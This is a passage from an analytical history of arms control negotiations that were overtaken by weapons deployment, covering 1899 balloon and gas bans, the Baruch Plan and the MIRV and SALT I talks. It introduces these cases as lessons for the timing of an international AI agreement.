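# Arms control talks overtaken by weapons fielded while they ran, and the timing of an AI agreement

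## How a weapon can outrun the talks about it

Arms control agreements, in which states limit the weapons they develop, hold or use, take time because governments must settle what to limit, how to check compliance and which states will join. Work on the weapon usually continues during the talks. Talks count as overtaken when governments test, produce or use the weapon so much during the negotiations that the limit first sought is no longer obtainable. The cases to compare range from the 1899 bans on air bombing and poison gas to the present Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and include the atomic bomb, missiles with several warheads, blinding lasers and cluster munitions. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence raise the same problem of timing.

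Milton Leitenberg's 1984 study for Sweden's foreign ministry, *Studies on Military R&D and Weapons Development*, traced how weapons get from laboratories to armies. Leitenberg wrote in its conclusion that by about 1970 it had become obvious that talks on a single major strategic weapon could take three to six years or longer, if they succeeded at all. While the talks ran, he wrote, military laboratories on one or both sides could produce several new systems that the agreement did not cover.

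### From the laboratory to use

A weapon moves through research, testing, production, fielding (also called deployment, when it enters service with armed forces) and use. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, whom Leitenberg quotes, described the path from science to military technology as a series of planned steps, spread over years or even decades, which governments can decide to take or not. Armed forces that want a weapon early sometimes start producing it before testing ends, which leaves negotiators less time between the first test and the first operational unit. States may also disagree about where one stage ends. The CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, from the Reagan years, attributes most of the ambiguities in the Soviet position to language, because Soviet negotiators were describing phases of American weapons development in Soviet terms that did not match them.

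Research is the stage of weapons development that outsiders can observe least. Much of it has more than one possible use. The microbiology that improves public health can also help prepare for biological warfare or defend against it. A general ban on military research would therefore require judging the intentions of individual scientists, an objection that Leitenberg also reports. Testing is much easier to observe. A nuclear explosion is an experiment on a geophysical scale, and a long-range missile must fly its course while transmitting measurements, called telemetry, that foreign antennas can collect.

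Larger weapons are usually harder to produce and field unnoticed. In *Verification Technologies* (1990), the Office of Technology Assessment advised the US Congress on how to monitor a coming US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. It noted that a heavy bomber needs an assembly hall big enough to hold it (the American B-1B is about 150 feet long), a large airstrip, test facilities and guarded stores for its nuclear weapons. Missile submarines are just as hard to hide. Mobile missiles that travel in sealed canisters need far fewer supporting facilities and are easier to conceal.

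Even the use of a weapon can stay hidden for a time. During the Vietnam War the United States sprayed herbicides in Indochina and tried to alter the weather there. According to Leitenberg, the enemy noticed the herbicides as soon as the spraying began, but the weather programme remained secret long after it started.

### How talks produce a rule

Most of the recent cases were discussed under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, describes a framework treaty with general provisions, to which states attach protocols that contain the prohibitions. The five protocols cover weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Any party may propose another protocol, and each party chooses which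 ones to join. On 1 July 2023 the convention had 126 parties, the blinding laser protocol 109 and the protocol on leftover explosives 97.

Talks start from a mandate, which sets what delegates may discuss and whether they may negotiate a binding text. According to the United Nations, the parties to the CCW set the mandate of their Group of Governmental Experts, which does the detailed work, at a yearly meeting or at a review conference every five years. A group with a mandate only to discuss cannot produce a treaty, however long it meets, and a failed attempt to widen the mandate usually causes a delay of at least a year.

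Decisions in the CCW need consensus, so one objecting state can stop them. The rule rests more on practice than on the convention's wording. A post on the blog Disarmament Insight (2011) observed that Article 8, which deals with new protocols, does not mention consensus and says only that states are to adopt protocols "in the same manner as this Convention". Campaigners regard the result as a veto. Acheson (2022), in *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW*, complained that Russia alone had overridden the great majority. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reported that the annual meeting had to proceed informally because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers. Majority voting would remove the veto, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, so a state that holds the weapon could lose the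 vote and stay outside.

Adopting a treaty's text does not bind any state. A state signs to show that it intends to join, then ratifies, usually after approval at home, and the treaty enters into force once a set number of states have ratified. The blinding laser protocol needed twenty ratifications. According to the Federation of American Scientists, states adopted it in October 1995, Hungary supplied the twentieth ratification in early 1998, and the protocol took effect six months later, nearly three years after its adoption.

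### What outsiders can check

To verify that others are keeping an agreement, a state can watch from a distance with its own satellites, radars and sensors, known as national technical means, or send inspectors into the other party's facilities, known as on-site inspection. According to a document released by the NRO, the US agency that runs spy satellites, the United States insisted on some form of on-site inspection from 1946 to 1970, and the Soviet Union usually answered that it would accept none before general and complete disarmament. Their first agreements on strategic arms, in 1972, avoided the dispute. As The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* recounts, each side relied on its own technical means, without inspections, and promised not to interfere with the other's. For the next fifteen years, until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles introduced regular inspections,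 the two powers could limit with any confidence only what a satellite or a radar could see.

Inspectors can do much that satellites cannot. They can confirm a declared stock, watch the destruction of weapons, monitor a factory's gates, count the warheads on a missile, or ask to enter a suspicious site. Inspections also expose the host's secrets. The Office of Technology Assessment put their direct cost under the 1987 treaty at about $40 million a year. Preparing sites to receive Soviet inspectors under the next treaty might cost a few hundred million dollars for some tens of sites, and tens of billions for many hundreds. The office found no formula for how much checking is enough. Most American politicians agreed that, at a minimum, monitoring should reveal a militarily significant violation in time to respond.

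A limit that is easy to check at one stage of a weapon's development can become impossible to check at the next, because outsiders can no longer see the same parts of the weapon. *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969), a report by a subcommittee of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, describes this problem with MIRVs, missiles carrying several warheads that each go to a different target. The United States and the Soviet Union could apparently observe each other's MIRV tests, but nobody outside could tell whether a missile in its silo held one warhead or more than a dozen. Once one side had tested enough to trust the weapon, the other would have to assume that deployment had begun and react accordingly, even if it had not. The subcommittee called this moment the "point of no return".

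The Office of Technology Assessment's *Monitoring Limits on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (1992) concluded that the United States could monitor day-to-day deployments of nuclear cruise missiles on ships at sea, perhaps with inspections on board. But it concluded that no monitoring system could find a hidden stockpile of these missiles if the rules still allowed versions with conventional warheads.

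A ban on a whole class of weapon is easier to check than a ceiling, because a cheater has no legal factories, bases or crews among which to hide illegal weapons. A state also gives up much less by accepting a total ban before it has bought the weapon, which favours early agreement. A later ban is still possible, since the 1987 treaty eliminated missiles that were already in service.

### Three ways of falling behind

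Arms control talks can succeed even when a weapon enters service before any rule exists. Disclosure of the American weather programme in Indochina led almost at once to negotiations, and states concluded a convention against hostile weather modification in 1977. It probably helped that the programme had little to recommend it. Leitenberg classed it and the other improvised operations in its group, including herbicides and chemical warfare, as operational failures, diplomatic disasters or both.

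A rule may also cover an older version of the weapon than the one in use. The 1972 convention on biological weapons prohibited development as well as possession, yet Leitenberg feared in 1984 that genetic engineering, which had matured after the signing, would erode it. Governments sometimes leave this kind of gap on purpose. In 1963 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support for a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere conditional on four safeguards, including an aggressive programme of underground tests, which the treaty still allowed.

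States may also agree on a ban that the states with the main arsenals do not join. This largely happened with cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. Such a treaty may still change behaviour by making the weapon disreputable, but it cannot oblige non-members to give it up.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the general timing problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been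 simple to alter the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted their effect on the air. Later the effect was easy to measure but hard to undo, because so many other technologies had come to depend on the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political obstacle, which is that groups with an interest in keeping a technology going gather around it.

Weapons fit the late half of this dilemma, that an established technology is hard to control, better than the early half, that its effects are hard to predict. Armed services and manufacturers acquire a stake in a fielded weapon, and a rival's possession of it adds a reason to keep it that didn't apply to the car. But people have often foreseen a weapon's effects quite well. In 1969, before the United States or the Soviet Union had deployed MIRVs, witnesses told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that deployment would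 make warheads impossible to count without inspection. This supports Croy's main criticism, that Collingridge treated prediction as all or nothing when it comes in degrees.

Collingridge's own remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy objected that flexibility costs money and that nobody can judge how much to buy without some forecast of the errors to come. Arms control adds a further difficulty, because a state that continues research to keep its options open may look to its rival as if it is preparing to deploy.

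In a 1981 study of five cases, which Leitenberg summarises, Makins looked for the favourable periods after a weapon is understood but before it is entrenched, and called them time windows. The first opens when development has gone far enough to show what the weapon would mean strategically, and closes when one side, but not the other, is ready to produce and deploy it. A ban is possible during this window. It can stay open for years if the engineers are stuck, as with missile defences in the 1960s, or if the military has little interest, as with cruise missiles in the early 1970s. It was brief for MIRVs, which developed quickly and smoothly. The second window opens once both sides have mastered the technology but have not finished deploying it. By then the military wants the weapon, and the likely result is a fairly permissive limit on numbers.

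### Delay as cause and as symptom

Whether faster talks would have helped depends partly on what drives weapons development. Solly Zuckerman, chief scientific adviser to Britain's defence minister from 1960 to 1966, held that laboratory technicians start the process and military chiefs merely pass on the technicians' views. If so, new weapons arrive whether or not a government has asked for them, and diplomats need to be quick. Leitenberg called this fatuous, arguing that political and military leaders put the scientists in the laboratories and pay them. The physicist Kosta Tsipis, somewhere between the two, thought that weapons tend to emerge when several separate technologies mature together, with leaders choosing which to fund. Leitenberg replied that many major systems, including the atomic bomb, began with an order from above.

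The evidence Leitenberg collected favours political choice as the reason weapons outrun talks, at least for large and expensive weapons, and this complicates the case for negotiating faster. A government that wants a weapon can let talks drag on while it builds it. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a Wilson Center working paper, describes Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger as wanting both an arms agreement and MIRVs, and a quicker negotiation would not by itself have stopped them wanting MIRVs.

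According to Leitenberg, the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to keep certain weapons out of Antarctica, outer space and the sea floor only because neither had a major programme that it thought worth deploying there. A 1964 American study had already concluded that missiles on the sea floor were impractical. These treaties may have come early and been easy to reach because neither side was interested in deploying the weapons, so they are weak evidence that early talks succeed where later ones fail.

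In each case, delay can explain the failure of the talks only if the states that mattered would have accepted the limit earlier. That means a government was at first willing, or at least undecided, and fielding the weapon then removed the means of checking compliance or created an arsenal the government would not give up. If the government opposed the limit as firmly before the first test as it did after deployment, a faster conference would only have led it to refuse sooner.

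## Early attempts: air bombing, poison gas and the atomic bomb, 1899 to 1949

Governments agreed in 1899 to ban air bombing and gas shells, when neither had much military use. Talks on the atomic bomb began in 1946, after the United States had dropped two.

### Air bombing

Russia put a ban on dropping explosives from balloons on the programme of the first Hague Peace Conference, according to the introductory note to *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* in a Swedish legal database. Armies had tried such attacks with poor results. In 1849 Austria sent paper balloons loaded with explosives over besieged Venice, and some blew back and exploded above the Austrian troops. *Declaration (IV,1)*, signed at The Hague in July 1899, banned for five years any attack from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". The ban applied only in wars between parties, and it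 stopped applying once an outside state joined the war. Any party could withdraw on a year's notice.

An American delegate, Captain William Crozier, proposed the five-year limit. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), a legal history by the US Air Force lawyer Ted Richard, sets out his reasoning. Crozier thought balloons were so inaccurate that their bombs might well hit noncombatants without helping the attacker. He wanted the rule to be temporary because he expected the technology to improve.

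The ban ended in September 1905, and no conference met to consider renewing it until 1907. By then steerable airships had arrived and aeroplanes were developing fast. France, the leading air power, opposed renewal. Germany had a significant airship fleet and Russia was quickly building up its own, while Britain and the United States had almost no military aircraft. *Hague Peace Convention*, a newspaper cable of August 1907, reported that thirty states voted for renewal in committee, five voted against, including France and Russia, and nine abstained. Germany supported renewal only on condition that it was unanimous.

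Of the 44 states, 27 adopted a new declaration, which the British government published as *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910). It was to last until the close of a third peace conference, which never met, so the ban has never expired. But France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* shows that Austria-Hungary signed but did not ratify, so Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify.

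The air powers preferred to treat aircraft like any other means of attack. The Hague regulations on land war already prohibited the bombardment of undefended towns. The 1907 conference adopted a French proposal to add the words "by any means whatsoever", which extended the prohibition to aircraft but left defended towns open to bombing.

On 1 November 1911 the Italian pilot Giulio Gavotti dropped small bombs by hand on Ottoman positions in Libya, the first bombing from an aeroplane. Three weeks later the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the House of Commons that Italy had not signed the 1907 declaration and that the sultan had not ratified it (Hansard 1911). *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey*, an editorial comment in the *American Journal of International Law*, concluded that the declaration bound neither side, because it did not bind even a party in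 a war with a non-party. Both countries still had to obey the rule on undefended towns. The declaration did not apply in the First World War either, because Germany, France, Russia and Serbia had not joined it.

After that war, governments turned from banning air bombing to regulating it. The Washington Conference of 1922 set up a commission of jurists, who drafted rules on air warfare at The Hague between December 1922 and February 1923. Article 24 of their draft allowed bombing only against military objectives. This would have filled a gap in the 1907 rules, which did not prohibit indiscriminate bombing of civilians in defended places, according to the Peace Palace Library's *Air Warfare and International Law*. Governments never adopted the draft in binding form, but the U.S. Naval Institute's *Air Bombardment Regulation* (1934) still described it as the best thinking available for a future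 convention.

The disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in February 1932 returned to the idea of abolition. Days earlier, Japanese aircraft had bombed a crowded district of Shanghai. In June President Herbert Hoover proposed scrapping all bombers, and a British draft of March 1933 would have banned bombing except for police purposes in outlying regions, which in practice meant the colonies. One technical obstacle was that air forces could convert airliners into bombers. Captain J. O. Fisher of the US Navy had argued in 1928 that if states scrapped their warplanes, the one with the largest commercial air fleet could take command of the air. The delegates also failed to reconcile Germany's demand for equal armaments with France's demand for security. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference petered out in 1934 without a treaty.

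Fisher was introducing Royse's *Aerial Bombardment* (1928), which argued that no state in modern times had voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage, and that conferences abolished only weapons of little use, such as the free balloon. Royse's claim is too strong as a general law, since the United States and the Soviet Union later scrapped working missiles under their 1987 treaty, but it fits the balloon declaration well. The declaration expired in 1905, but a permanent ban would probably have achieved little, because France or Germany could have left it with a year's notice once airships became useful.

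### Poison gas

The gas declaration of 1899 had no expiry date. According to *Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague*, it forbade projectiles that had "for their sole purpose the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The United States did not sign. Its naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected that no such shell was yet in practical use, so states would be voting without knowing its effects.

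The declaration's wording left two gaps. The word "projectiles" did not obviously cover other ways of spreading gas, and "sole purpose" could be read to allow a shell that also scattered shrapnel. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened several thousand cylinders of chlorine in their own trenches and let the wind carry the gas over the Allied lines. Defenders of the attack argued that the declaration did not apply because the troops had fired no projectile. Germany also accused France of using gas first. Critics replied that the attack defeated the declaration's evident purpose, and that the Hague regulations on land war separately prohibited poison and poisoned weapons.

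In this case the declaration's wording did not cover the method of attack, which was used sixteen years after the declaration was adopted, with no negotiations under way. Broader wording would have removed Germany's legal argument, but it would probably not have kept gas off the battlefield. Britain released chlorine from cylinders at Loos in September 1915, and in 1916 both sides fired shells filled with lethal gas, which the declaration plainly covered.

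The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the gap by prohibiting the use in war of poisonous gases and all similar liquids, materials or devices, however they were delivered. It did not ban making or storing them, and many parties reserved the right to use such weapons if they were used against them first.

### The atomic bomb

American officials knew that their monopoly on the atomic bomb would be temporary, but they disagreed about how long it would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the wartime research, expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, reports that other American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years.

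In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson, with a board of advisers under David Lilienthal, prepared the American position. The advisers reasoned that making fuel for peaceful reactors and making explosive for bombs require mostly the same steps, so inspectors in a national plant would have to judge what its owners intended. They proposed that an international authority own and run every dangerous plant, so that anyone else found operating one would be in obvious breach. They expected that a government that seized one of the authority's plants would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat, which would give other states time to act.

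The financier Bernard Baruch presented the revised plan to the commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed that states first agree on a charter for the authority, which would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control. The authority would then take over dangerous activities in stages. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over all its knowledge of how to produce atomic energy only once the whole system was operating effectively, with penalties in place. Baruch gave no dates for the stages.

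He also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. He was referring to this punishment when he warned that "to delay may be to die." He set no deadline for the negotiations, and he thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch.

Bush had defended the staged approach because the United States was sending its armies home while the Soviet Union kept large forces. Giving up the bomb in one step, he argued, would leave the Soviet side stronger. President Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. The same month, the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

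Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June by proposing the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons and would destroy existing bombs within three months. Committees would then work out how to check compliance. The Soviet Union wanted to keep the veto. It later accepted periodic inspection of declared plants, but its proposals included almost nothing on how to find secret ones.

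Each government asked the other to take the larger risk first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its weapons work while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before any system existed to catch a cheater. In 1947 the delegates also disagreed about what "destruction" meant. A Soviet amendment required states to destroy their bombs but did not cover the nuclear material inside, which was the more dangerous part.

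The commission approved its first report, based largely on the American proposals, on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It approved a second report in September 1947, again with ten votes, but this time the Soviet Union voted against and only Poland abstained. In its third report, in May 1948, the commission admitted deadlock. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution endorsing the reports that summer. The General Assembly backed the majority plan in the autumn by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but its vote was not binding.

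The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, ending the American monopoly about a year later than Bush and Conant had predicted in 1944. An agreement to prevent a second nuclear arsenal was no longer possible. The Assembly suspended the commission's work that November, but the talks had stalled long before the test. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, calls the Baruch Plan a dead letter by early 1947.

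### Whether another offer could have worked

Critics have faulted both the timing and the terms of the American offer. Henry Stimson, who left office as secretary of war in September 1945, wanted to bring the Soviet Union into atomic development as soon as possible after the war, before suspicion grew. The government consulted Britain and Canada first and approached Moscow only in December. According to one account that Wu cites, this looked like a conspiracy to the Soviet leaders. Truman dismissed Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, after he publicly urged closer cooperation during the talks.

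Critics of the terms most often object to Baruch's demand over the veto. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official, argued that it gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse that had little to do with atomic controls. In 1947 a Soviet amendment would have let the control body decide by majority "in appropriate cases". Bechhoefer thought this was an opening the American side should have explored. The historian Joseph Lieberman suggested a larger trade, in which the United States would accept Soviet dominance in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union would admit foreign inspectors. Wu considered this impossible to prove or disprove.

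Soviet evidence that emerged later weakens these arguments. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a commentary on documents from Stalin's files, dates his crash programme to build a bomb to August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The files show that the Soviet position then shifted somewhat. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that it seemed to reject verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But the commentary presents this as an effort to make the Soviet alternative look coherent, not as evidence that Stalin thought an agreement possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin believed Truman would keep his.

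Gromyko was recalling events long afterwards, and he could not know how Stalin would have answered an offer that nobody made. But his account fits the date of the crash programme, and it suggests that a better offer in 1946 would also have failed. American overconfidence probably mattered less than the critics thought. If American officials had expected a Soviet bomb by 1949, they might have conceded more on the veto, but that would not have settled which side had to disarm or open up first.

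Stimson's proposal came after the Soviet decision. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it and to begin discussing control. They rejected the idea that September. Soviet spies were already reporting on the project and a small Soviet programme was under way, so an approach then might have failed as well. But it would have reached Stalin before Hiroshima and before he ordered the crash programme.

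## Multiple-warhead missiles and the first SALT talks, 1965 to 1972

In January 1967 the United States invited the Soviet Union to negotiate limits on strategic weapons, the long-range nuclear forces each could fire at the other's territory. Neither country had yet flight-tested a MIRV. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, opened almost three years later, and their first phase ended in May 1972 with a treaty on missile defences and a five-year accord on missile launchers. By then American MIRVs had been in service for nearly two years, and neither agreement limited them.

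### What a MIRV does

The simplest ballistic missile carries one warhead. Some missiles of the 1960s released several warheads that fell around a single target, like pellets from a shotgun. A MIRV aims each warhead separately. After the main engines burn out, a small upper stage called the bus turns and slightly changes its speed, releases one warhead, then adjusts again before releasing the next. The targets can be many miles apart.

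MIRVs gave the United States more firepower without more missiles. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a short history of the talks, the country had not increased its number of strategic missiles since 1967, when it had 1,054 on land and 656 on submarines. Fitting several warheads to each was much cheaper than digging new silos or building new submarines.

The other argument for MIRVs concerned anti-ballistic missile systems, or ABMs, which fire interceptors at incoming warheads. Against single-warhead missiles, a defender needs roughly one interceptor per missile, and more if interceptors sometimes miss. If each missile carries three warheads, the defender needs three times as many interceptors for the same number of missiles. MIRVs were therefore an obvious way to counter ABMs, and limiting ABMs would remove much of the case for MIRVs.

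Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, calls the Soviet ABM sites around Moscow the trigger for the American MIRV programme. The dates fit this only loosely, because Kieninger puts the start of construction in the summer of 1966, and President Lyndon Johnson had approved MIRVs in January 1965. At the time, officials justified the programme as a hedge against future Soviet defences and as a cheap way to multiply the force, and the second reason did not depend on what the Soviet Union built. In July 1970 David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, wanted the Soviet Union to keep a small ABM system around Moscow because that would make MIRVs easier to justify to Congress.

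MIRVs also threatened missiles in their silos. An attacker with single-warhead missiles must spend at least one missile for each silo it destroys, so firing first gives it no numerical advantage. A missile with several accurate warheads might destroy several silos, each holding a missile with several warheads of its own. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described land-based MIRVs as a "good killer, but not a good survivor". In a crisis, both sides would have a reason to fire their missiles before they lost them.

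### Two calendars

| Date | The weapon | The talks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 1965 | Johnson approves the MIRV programme | No talks |
| January to June 1967 | Development continues | Johnson proposes talks; the Glassboro summit fails to start them |
| July to August 1968 | First flight test, 16 August | The two powers announce talks on 1 July; the invasion of Czechoslovakia stops them |
| June 1969 | Seven Minuteman tests completed, 21 more planned over the next year | Washington proposes an opening date |
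| November to December 1969 | Testing continues | Exploratory round in Helsinki |
| April 1970 | Testing nears its end | Both sides make MIRV offers in Vienna |
| June 1970 | First MIRVs enter service | The Vienna round continues |
| May 1972 | Deployment continues | Nixon and Brezhnev sign in Moscow |

Minuteman III, the new version of the main American land-based missile, carried three warheads. If the air force spread its 28 planned tests evenly, it had completed about 16 when delegates met in Helsinki and about 24 when they met in Vienna. The first Minuteman III missiles went on alert at Minot, North Dakota, in June 1970. The first submarine armed with Poseidon, the navy's MIRV missile, went on patrol in March 1971.

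### Johnson's offer, 1966 to 1968

The Soviet ABM system worried Johnson because Congress and the military would press for an American one, and a race in defences could wreck any wider improvement in relations. In December 1966 Llewellyn Thompson, his adviser on Soviet affairs, suggested to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the two countries negotiate a freeze on both offensive and defensive weapons. Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, on 21 January 1967, and five weeks later Kosygin agreed in principle to exchange views.

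Johnson and Kosygin met in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Johnson repeatedly raised strategic arms, but Kosygin kept changing the subject. The Politburo, the Soviet party leadership, had not authorized him to bargain. After the summit failed, Johnson approved a limited anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system called Sentinel.

The Soviet Union had a military reason to wait. It had rejected an American freeze proposal in 1964 because a freeze would have locked in its inferiority. At the end of 1966 American planners expected it to have at most about 550 land-based launchers by mid-1968, roughly half the American number, and Kieninger argues that its leaders wanted parity before they negotiated. An official American history released by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, does not fully explain the stalling but reports considerable opposition within the Soviet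 government, apparently centred on the military. The deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, gave the first sign of change in a speech to the United Nations on 26 April 1968. On 1 July the two governments announced that they would begin talks "in the nearest future".

American officials also disagreed about MIRVs during the delay. In January 1967 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, pressed Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, to speed up MIRV development. McNamara and the State Department opposed the programme because they thought it would only push the Soviet Union to build MIRVs too. State Department officials drafted a freeze on tests of every new type of strategic weapon, which would have covered MIRVs without naming them. The Chiefs replied that any ban on MIRV tests would need on-site inspection, although the available evidence suggested that satellites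 could monitor one.

Johnson and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, appear to have accepted by mid-1968 that a serious agreement would have to ban MIRVs. They left the ban out of the opening American position because they expected the Chiefs to fight it. The resulting compromise kept a ban possible by having the delegation refer any Soviet proposal for one to Washington. The Chiefs agreed to this position in mid-August, around the time Minuteman III and Poseidon first flew.

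Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August, and the White House cancelled the summit it had planned to announce the next day. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who worked on the American position, later argued that Johnson and Rusk would have been ready to propose a complete ban on MIRVs and ABMs if the talks had begun that autumn. He knew the officials involved, so his view deserves some weight. But Johnson had only months left in office and would have had to overrule the Chiefs, and nobody knows how the Soviet Union would have responded. Johnson kept seeking a summit even after Richard Nixon won the November election, but Nixon let the Soviet leaders know that he would not be bound by any agreement Johnson made. Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, correctly predicted that the new administration might need a year to get back to the same point.

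### What each side could check

A ban on MIRVs could apply to testing, production or deployment, and outsiders could observe these to very different degrees.

Testing was the most visible, because each country could follow the other's flights from outside. American intelligence was already watching Soviet flights closely. In April 1969, Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, reported on tests of the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile, which was flown across the Soviet Union from Tyuratam in Kazakhstan (Laird, 1969, *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon*).

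The Soviet Union was testing SS-9s with three warheads, and American officials disagreed about whether the missile aimed each one separately or only scattered them. The State Department's *Preface* to its volume of SALT documents lists this controversy among the obstacles in the nine months before the talks began. A broad enough test ban would have made such disputes less important, because it would have covered any missile that released several warheads, whether or not it aimed them separately.

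Production was much harder to observe. Workers could assemble the bus and the warheads indoors, in buildings of ordinary size. Analysts could count the silos around a missile base in satellite photographs, but they could not see what workers were putting inside the missiles at a factory.

Deployed missiles were the hardest case because nobody outside could count the warheads on a missile in its silo, as a special American intelligence estimate concluded in July 1968 and the House subcommittee warned in 1969. An inspector would have had to look under the missile's nose cone, and the Soviet Union refused such inspections.

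An agreement without inspectors therefore had to rest on a test ban reached before either side passed the subcommittee's "point of no return". A country that had completed all 28 test flights could obey a ban and still put MIRVs on its missiles, while a rival that had not started testing could not. So each American test made a ban less useful to the Soviet Union and harder for it to accept, though no harder to verify.

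Some American officials also feared secret tests. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* (1969) record that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wanted the administration to develop a single answer to several questions, including who would gain from a ban on deployment or from a ban on testing, and what to do about clandestine tests. To make a new weapon reliable, the Soviet Union would have had to hide a series of long-range test flights, which would have been considerably harder than hiding one.

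### Linkage and the delay of 1969

Nixon spent most of 1969 reviewing the American position. On 17 February he told Dobrynin that the start of arms talks would depend on progress on political issues elsewhere, a policy known as linkage. He mainly wanted Soviet help in getting the United States out of the Vietnam War. Dobrynin answered that he saw no direct connection. Kieninger thinks Vietnam was a poor test of Soviet good faith, because Moscow armed North Vietnam but had limited influence over its conduct in the peace talks.

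Officials at the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) wanted to keep the war separate from strategic arms. The administration was also not well coordinated. In early May, Thompson told Dobrynin, under instructions, that Washington hoped soon to discuss a date and place for the talks. Kissinger complained to Nixon, in a note the State Department later published, that the president had not yet decided how to proceed. The United States proposed a date in June. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on that approach records that Dobrynin agreed to report it to Moscow, while Gerard Smith, the head of ACDA and chief American negotiator, looked for a site that would reduce the "circus" around the talks. The Soviet government did not agree to a date until October, so it caused part of that year's delay.

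### "Stop Where We Are"

In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, wrote to Nixon urging him to propose an immediate joint moratorium on MIRV testing while the talks took place. In June, 45 members of Congress warned that the "nuclear genie" would be out of the bottle once MIRV testing was complete and large-scale ABM deployment had begun. Kissinger advised Nixon that a moratorium "would tie your hand on strategic arms questions."

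On 9 May, Smith had sent the secretary of state, William Rogers, a broader proposal he called "Stop Where We Are". It would have frozen the number of land-based launchers and banned mobile ones, along with MIRVs and ABMs. Smith argued that each side already had enough missiles to retaliate after any attack and that neither was seeking the ability to win by striking first. The freeze would halt the rapid Soviet build-up of large missiles, which worried Washington most, and without Soviet ABMs the main official reason for MIRVs would disappear. A comprehensive ban would also be easier to check than separate limits, because any new silo or new kind of test would be a violation.

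The MIRV ban was in America's own interest, according to ACDA's figures. ACDA predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each SS-9. If it had 400 of these missiles, it could launch 3,200 warheads, about three for each of the 1,054 American land-based launchers. With single warheads, the same 400 missiles could have hit at most 400 silos.

The effect depends on how reliably each warhead destroys its target. Suppose each warhead has a 60 per cent chance of destroying a silo, independent of the others. Three warheads per silo would leave about 6 per cent of the silos intact (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), or roughly 67 of 1,054. Four hundred single warheads would destroy about 240 silos and leave more than 800. Safeguard, the ABM system that Nixon announced in March 1969 to protect American missile sites, would have had a few hundred interceptors. Even if 300 of them each stopped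 a warhead, 2,900 warheads would remain.

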